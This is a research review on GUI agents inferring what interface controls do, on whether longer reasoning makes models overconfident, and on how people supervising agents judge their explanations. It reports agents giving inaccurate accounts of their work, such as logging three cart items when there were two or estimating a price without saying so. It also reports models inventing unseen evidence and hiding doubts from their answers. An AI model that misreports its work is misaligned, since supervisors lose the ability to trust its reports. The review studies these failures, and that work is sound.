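Xie, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-explorer*, measured how much seeing the result of a click helps a model identify what a control does. They asked models about 500 controls from 43 phone apps. In one test, the model got a single screenshot with its accessibility tree and a description of the task. In the other, it also got the screen that followed the click. An answer counted as correct if it contained at least half of the keywords that human experts had chosen. The table gives error rates.

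| Model | Before the click only | Before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 22.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 18.2% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.6% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.2% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B with notes from exploration | 6.8% | 6.4% |

Showing the models the result of the click removed only about a seventh to a quarter of their errors. The models may have misread the second screen, or it may not have shown enough. Keyword scoring will also have rejected some correct answers, so some of the remaining errors may not be real.

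Notes from earlier exploration helped much more. GUI-explorer invents tasks based on the functions an app declares in its installation files, carries them out, and records what each click did. Each note pairs a picture of the control with a sentence such as "Clicking this button opens search history." When the agent later sees a control that looks the same, the software retrieves the note. The notes cut Qwen2-VL-72B's error rate from 22.8% to 6.8% before the model had clicked anything. GPT-4o seems to have written the notes, so some of the improvement may come from another model's help.

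The notes also helped agents complete more tasks. On a set of difficult phone tasks, an agent built on GPT-4o completed 53.7% with the notes and about 12 percentage points less without them. The agent took about 66 seconds per step.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer errors in both columns. The gap between the columns is harder to predict, because clicking controls provides less new information to a model that can already describe most of them correctly.

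Knowledge gained this way goes out of date. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors*, compared old and new versions of 20 popular apps and found that only 44% of 176 tasks still required the same steps. Other tasks had gained or lost steps, or involved renamed controls.

Outdated notes can make a model less accurate. When Han and colleagues gave a conventionally trained 8-billion-parameter model correct notes, its accuracy per step rose by 13.1 points, but notes with a wrong final part lowered it by 3.7. They then trained the model to decide whether to follow, partly follow or ignore each note before acting. After this training, correct notes raised its accuracy by 20.4 points, and notes with a wrong final part raised it by 8.2. The benefit was less reliable on live tasks. On AndroidWorld, notes still lowered the success rate of both models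 trained this way by about 2 points, averaged over correct and altered notes.

### When a trial click teaches nothing

Clicking a control gives evidence about what it does only if its possible functions would produce different screens. If the list in the warehouse program redraws the same way whether the icon fetches records or sends them, the new screenshot contains no information about which one happened, and reasoning for longer won't change this.

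Systems that learn from clicks avoid this problem by leaving out controls with no visible effect. GUI-explorer discards any click that leaves the screen unchanged, on the assumption that the click failed. That is often true, but the rule also discards clicks on a button that silently sends a message or changes a setting on a server. *AutoGUI* drops changes that reveal little. Its checking models also receive only the change in the interface, so they could approve a description that fits the screen but misses the real effect. The high accuracy of these methods therefore applies to controls with visible effects, and there seems to be no comparable figure for the rest.

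Han and colleagues note that exploration largely can't reach content that requires a login or depends on a server's decisions. Their tests started from freshly installed apps, logged out where possible. This is safe, but it leaves out the shared files, payments and account settings where a wrong click can do the most harm.

Some effects are visible but permanent. An agent that clicks an unlabelled icon and sees a folder disappear learns what the icon does only after the folder is gone. GUI-explorer can try many branches of an app because it restores the earlier state after each one. However, restoring a test phone to a saved state does not remove a sent email from the recipient's inbox.

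Even a harmless and visible effect helps only if the agent interprets it correctly. *MobiFlow* (2026) describes phone agents that carried on as if a click had opened the next page when it had not. Trying several things at once makes a result harder to interpret, so the exploration system in *UI-KOBE* (2026) takes one action at a time and records what changed. For web agents, the survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026) describes WebOperator, a method that filters out some actions before carrying them out and backtracks only where this is safe.

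An agent can sometimes design a trial that shows what a control does. If it doesn't know whether an icon fetches or sends records, it could enter a distinctive value in a test record, click the icon, and see whether the value is still there. Longer reasoning could help here, since the agent has to work out what each possible function would do and find a test that distinguishes them. It also needs a test record that nobody minds losing. If there isn't one, it can ask the user, who may know what the icon does and will at least know which data must not be lost.

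## Whether reasoning makes models surer of wrong answers

An agent will hover over an unfamiliar icon, or ask the user about it, only if it treats its first guess as uncertain. The closest experiments on how longer reasoning affects a model's certainty use videos, factual questions and exam problems instead of interface controls, and they mostly test models from 2024 and 2025.

These experiments also measure different things, because a model can become "more confident" in several ways:

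- It can give its answer a higher probability, either in words ("90% sure") or in the internal probabilities from which it picks each token.
- It can abstain less often.
- It can write more assertively or in more detail, for instance by leaving out "probably" or adding supporting observations.

An agent could change in one of these ways and not the others. For example, it might write that an icon "probably" refreshes the list and still click it every time.

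A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70 of every 100 answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. If only 40 are correct, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Researchers often group a model's answers by confidence and take a weighted average of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which they call the calibration error. If an icon has eight equally likely functions, a well-calibrated agent would give any guess a confidence of 12.5%.

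### Videos that do not show the answer

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, tested 16 vision-language models on questions about simulated physics videos. The benchmark has 1,404 pairs, each made up of an answerable case and an unanswerable one. A case can be unanswerable for any of these reasons:

- A wall hides the outcome.
- The video stops before the outcome, in a scene too chaotic to predict.
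- The video is complete, but the question makes no sense, such as one about the weight of the colour red.
- The video is complete, but it does not reveal the detail that the question asks for.

The researchers call any definite answer to an unanswerable case a confabulation. This comes closer to a false account of an unfamiliar control than most of the agent benchmarks do, because the information is missing. But the definition is looser, since it counts lucky guesses and no action follows from the answer.

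The next table shows how often four models abstained on unanswerable cases, first with less reasoning and then with more. The ordinary prompt did not mention abstaining, while the other told the model to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient.

| Model | Comparison | Ordinary prompt | Told it may abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Thinking off / on | 34% / 49% | 63% / 78% |
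| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low / normal reasoning | 30% / 30% | 86% / 83% |
| GPT-5 | No reasoning / high effort | 12% / 10% | 66% / 57% |
| Qwen3-VL | Instruct / thinking variant | 38% / 29% | 66% / 74% |

Under the ordinary prompt, reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash abstain more and Qwen3-VL abstain less, and hardly affected the other two models. Pramono and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how developers trained the reasoning, for example whether they rewarded committed answers without penalising speculation. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it.

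The researchers compared question types using results from an earlier version of the benchmark, before they corrected or removed some faulty items. In that version, thinking raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's abstention rate by 4 to 13 points on every type. The closest match to an unfamiliar icon is a question about a detail that a complete video doesn't reveal, because the icon is also fully visible and only its function is missing. On these questions, thinking raised Gemini's abstention rate from 11.6% to 16.6% but lowered Qwen3-VL's from 33.8% to 19.9%.

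Permission to abstain mattered more than reasoning did. It raised GPT-5's abstention rate from 12% to 66% without reasoning. It also reversed the result for Qwen3-VL, whose thinking variant then abstained more often than the instruct variant, though it also declined more of the answerable questions (5.5% against 2.8%). Computer-use agents often get the opposite instruction. The agents in BLIND-ACT, for example, had to try their best before reporting failure.

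### Invented evidence and missing doubts

The researchers sampled about 100 confabulations from each of six models and had Claude Opus 4.6 label what they contained. Between 87% and 99% reported something the video did not show. In one case, a wall hid the action completely, but the model wrote that an object hit the far wall at 3.2 seconds and bounced back.

Models that answered without thinking invented observations about as often as those that reasoned first, so extended reasoning can't be the main cause. Gemini 3.1 Pro invented them more often with low reasoning (96%) than with normal reasoning (87%), but the two figures are hard to compare because Claude read the reasoning trace only for the normal version.

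In the three thinking models, 17% to 24% of the failed attempts had a trace that expressed doubt and an answer that left it out. In the other failures, roughly four in five, even the full trace expressed no doubt.

Qwen3-VL's thinking variant had the highest rate of unvoiced doubt (24%) and abstained less than the instruct variant, so Pramono and colleagues say that it overrides its own doubts. This evidence is incomplete because the sample contains only failures, which leaves out every attempt in which the model had doubts and then abstained. The difference from Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of 20% could also easily be chance, with about 100 cases per model.

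The internal activity of some models also contains a signal of missing evidence that doesn't appear in their text. The researchers trained simple classifiers on this activity in Qwen3-VL-8B and two other small models. The classifiers could often tell unanswerable cases from answerable ones, even when the model had invented an answer. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they ranked a random unanswerable case above a random answerable one 57% to 91% of the time, depending on the types of case used for training and testing. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best-performing layer after seeing the results.

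They then strengthened this signal while Qwen3-VL-8B answered questions about videos that did show the answer. When the prompt allowed abstention, the model's rate of needless abstention rose from 11% to 54%. Under the ordinary prompt, it rose only from 0% to 1%. The ordinary prompt seems to keep this model from abstaining even when the internal signal is strong.

An unfamiliar icon may not produce much of a signal, because the toolbar in the warehouse program looks intact, like a video that stops early. Signals taken mainly from the hidden-outcome videos worked well on other types of case, but those from videos that stopped early mostly did not. The researchers attribute the difference to how visible the gap in the evidence is, since a wall makes it obvious and an early stop does not.

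### Two opposite results on stated and internal confidence

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven models more than 15,000 exam questions on 57 subjects. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, first answered with a letter alone, then answered again after reasoning in at least three steps. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to the letter it chose. This probability was higher after reasoning in all seven models, and it rose more for wrong answers than for right ones.

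Confidence in wrong answers had more room to rise because it started lower. The effect on calibration is better evidence of overconfidence. Calibration error rose in five of the seven models, for instance from 11 to 28 points in Llama 3.1 8B, and fell slightly in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. On questions where a model chose the same option both times, the error rose in all seven. Accuracy on those questions was the same both times, so the change must come from the model's confidence.

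The probability a model gives an answer letter after reasoning may partly reflect the text it has just written, not only its belief in the answer. Once a model has argued for option b, "b" is the likely next token even if the argument is bad. The probability can rise even when the reasoning doesn't support the answer. In one example, a model wrongly listed all four options as symptoms of anaphylaxis, then picked one as the exception and gave it about 10 percentage points more probability than it did without reasoning.

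Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models built on the same base models, all with about 32 billion parameters, and had each model choose one of ten confidence bands for its answer. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons.

The reasoning models' calibration also improved as the trace went on, unlike that of the ordinary models. Removing the passages that explored alternatives or backtracked made calibration worse. Showing ordinary models examples of this kind of reasoning improved their calibration, so the content of the trace seems to matter, not only the training that produced it.

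The results for Qwen3-32B look unreliable. It is the only model in the study whose thinking can be switched on and off, so it would otherwise provide the cleanest comparison. But its published scores with thinking on are identical to those of QwQ, a different model, on every set of questions, probably because of a copying error. Without Qwen3-32B, the reasoning models still do better in at least 27 of 30 comparisons.

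The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they made different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues compared long, exploratory reasoning with a short argument, since their ordinary models also reasoned step by step, while Fu and colleagues compared a short argument with none. A short argument for one answer could raise a model's confidence too far, and considering alternatives could lower it again. The studies also measured confidence differently, one by the confidence the model stated and the other by the probability it gave to the answer's letter. These can differ, since a model can state 60% confidence in an answer whose letter it was almost certain to write.

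### Hard questions bring the overconfidence back

The kind of question also matters. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the same pairs of models, Qwen2.5-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the second of which was trained on a larger model's reasoning traces. The table combines results from both studies, with the ordinary model first.

| Questions | Study | Correct | Calibration error (points) |
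|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | Yoon and colleagues | 71.8% / 72.7% | 12.9 / 4.2 |
| NonambigQA (facts) | Yoon and colleagues | 51.7% / 49.1% | 29.7 / 19.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | Zeng and colleagues | 9.7% / 65.7% | 75.2 / 24.0 |
| FreshQA (facts, some recent) | Zeng and colleagues | 35.2% / 36.3% | 43.8 / 48.3 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | Zeng and colleagues | 5.3% / 7.3% | 62.3 / 70.2 |

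The reasoning model was better calibrated where it knew or could work out a fair share of the answers, and worse where it mostly could not. This may be because it seldom reported low confidence. On TriviaQA, it rarely stated a confidence below 55%, which is reasonable for a model that gets most answers right but far too high for one that gets 7% right. An agent that did the same would be badly overconfident when guessing which of eight possible functions an icon has.

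The reasoning model also abstained much less, in line with the higher answer rates that Zhao and colleagues found in some models. On SimpleQA and FreshQA combined, Qwen2.5-32B declined 2,492 questions, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B declined 76. On questions that only the reasoning model answered, it was right 3.7% of the time, and its calibration error of about 72 points implies an average stated confidence of about 75%.

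These questions are probably the closest match in either study to a control the model doesn't know. But the two models had different training, so the result doesn't show that writing more caused the overconfidence. The result may also apply mainly to small models. The far larger DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated on SimpleQA than its ordinary counterpart, with an error of 32 points rather than 52, though it too abstained much less.

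### Doubts that say little about a particular answer

If reasoning models voice doubts more often, a supervisor might use those doubts as a warning. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label 15,282 traces from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Depending on the benchmark, reasoning models expressed uncertainty in 25% to 85% of their traces, compared with 4% to 28% for ordinary models.

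Traces that expressed uncertainty led to a correct answer 14 to 16 percentage points less often than the others. That is desirable, because expressed doubt should signal a higher chance of error. But much of the gap probably arises because hard questions produce both doubt and errors. To check this, the researchers had Qwen3-4B attempt each of 250 mathematics problems eight times and compared attempts at the same problem. The thinking version was right about equally often with and without expressed doubt, while the ordinary version was right 9 percentage points less often when it expressed doubt.

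The thinking version's doubts could therefore help identify hard problems, but not failed attempts. That might be enough for an unfamiliar control, where the agent only needs to notice that the icon is a hard case and hover over it. But a model that voices doubt in most of its traces would also stop to check icons it knows well.

Another label marked answers where GPT-4o judged that a text-only model's confidence matched the strength of its reasoning. Those answers were correct 99.6% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. The label is probably much less useful than this gap suggests, because GPT-4o was given the correct answer and could have called a trace overconfident because the answer was wrong. A supervisor who doesn't know what an icon does could not make that judgment. Thinking models received the label about as often as ordinary ones.

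Zeng and colleagues found that when models reasoned longer on science questions, they stated lower confidence and were right less often. Harder questions could again explain both.

### How people judge longer and more confident explanations

A wrong account of a control does more harm if it also convinces the person supervising the agent. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of length most directly. The researchers varied the length and wording of explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and 179 people estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. People judged the answers more accurately when the wording reflected the model's internal confidence.

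In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied how confident a model's reasoning sounded. Each of 800 participants read one model's reasoning about a moral question with a picture and said whether it contained an error. They reported an error in 50.4% of hedged traces, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Their agreement with the model's verdict and their trust in the model barely changed with the tone.

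These rates seem to include traces without any error, since people caught an average of 58% of the planted errors. Confident wording may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct detections. The type of error mattered more than the tone. People noticed 66% of invented details but only 39% of missing steps. In the warehouse program, the agent's trace is missing a step, because it never addresses which way the data will move.

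Showing people a complete reasoning trace had a more mixed effect. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems and a model's answers, half of which were wrong. The table shows how often people accepted the answers in four of the five conditions, each with 25 people.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
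|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, full traces made people accept more right answers and no more wrong ones, which doesn't support their conclusion that traces are persuasive but not informative. The results for the one-sided argument fit that conclusion better, but with about 100 judgments of wrong answers in each condition, a four-point difference is weak evidence. Even the seven-point drop with arguments on both sides could be chance.

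Other experiments suggest that explanations often raise people's confidence more than their understanding. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a model would answer follow-up questions. Explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. It also found that inconsistencies in an explanation could reduce this effect, but a false explanation of an icon can contain none.

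No experiment seems to have varied the length or fluency of a computer-use agent's explanations. The closest evidence comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser while a person supervises it. Each study recruited 12 people.

One task in the first study was to work out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. In six of the 12 completed attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed. On another task, the agent logged three items in a shopping cart that held two, and the person supervising it believed the log.

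In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong result often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants caught 39% of wrong results when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the two displays, which may explain part of the gap. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents (2025)* describes a related problem, in which people supervising an agent narrowed their attention to the path it had chosen.

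The last Magentic-UI study compared the ordinary trace with a new display that linked the requirements and assumptions to the evidence. Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary trace and 77.1% with the new display, a difference too small to mean much with 12 participants. But when participants missed an error, they were more confident in their verdict with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than with the ordinary trace (3.6). The new display's green check marks may have contributed, because they appeared beside any requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false. In the warehouse program, the display would have put a check mark beside "stock list is current".
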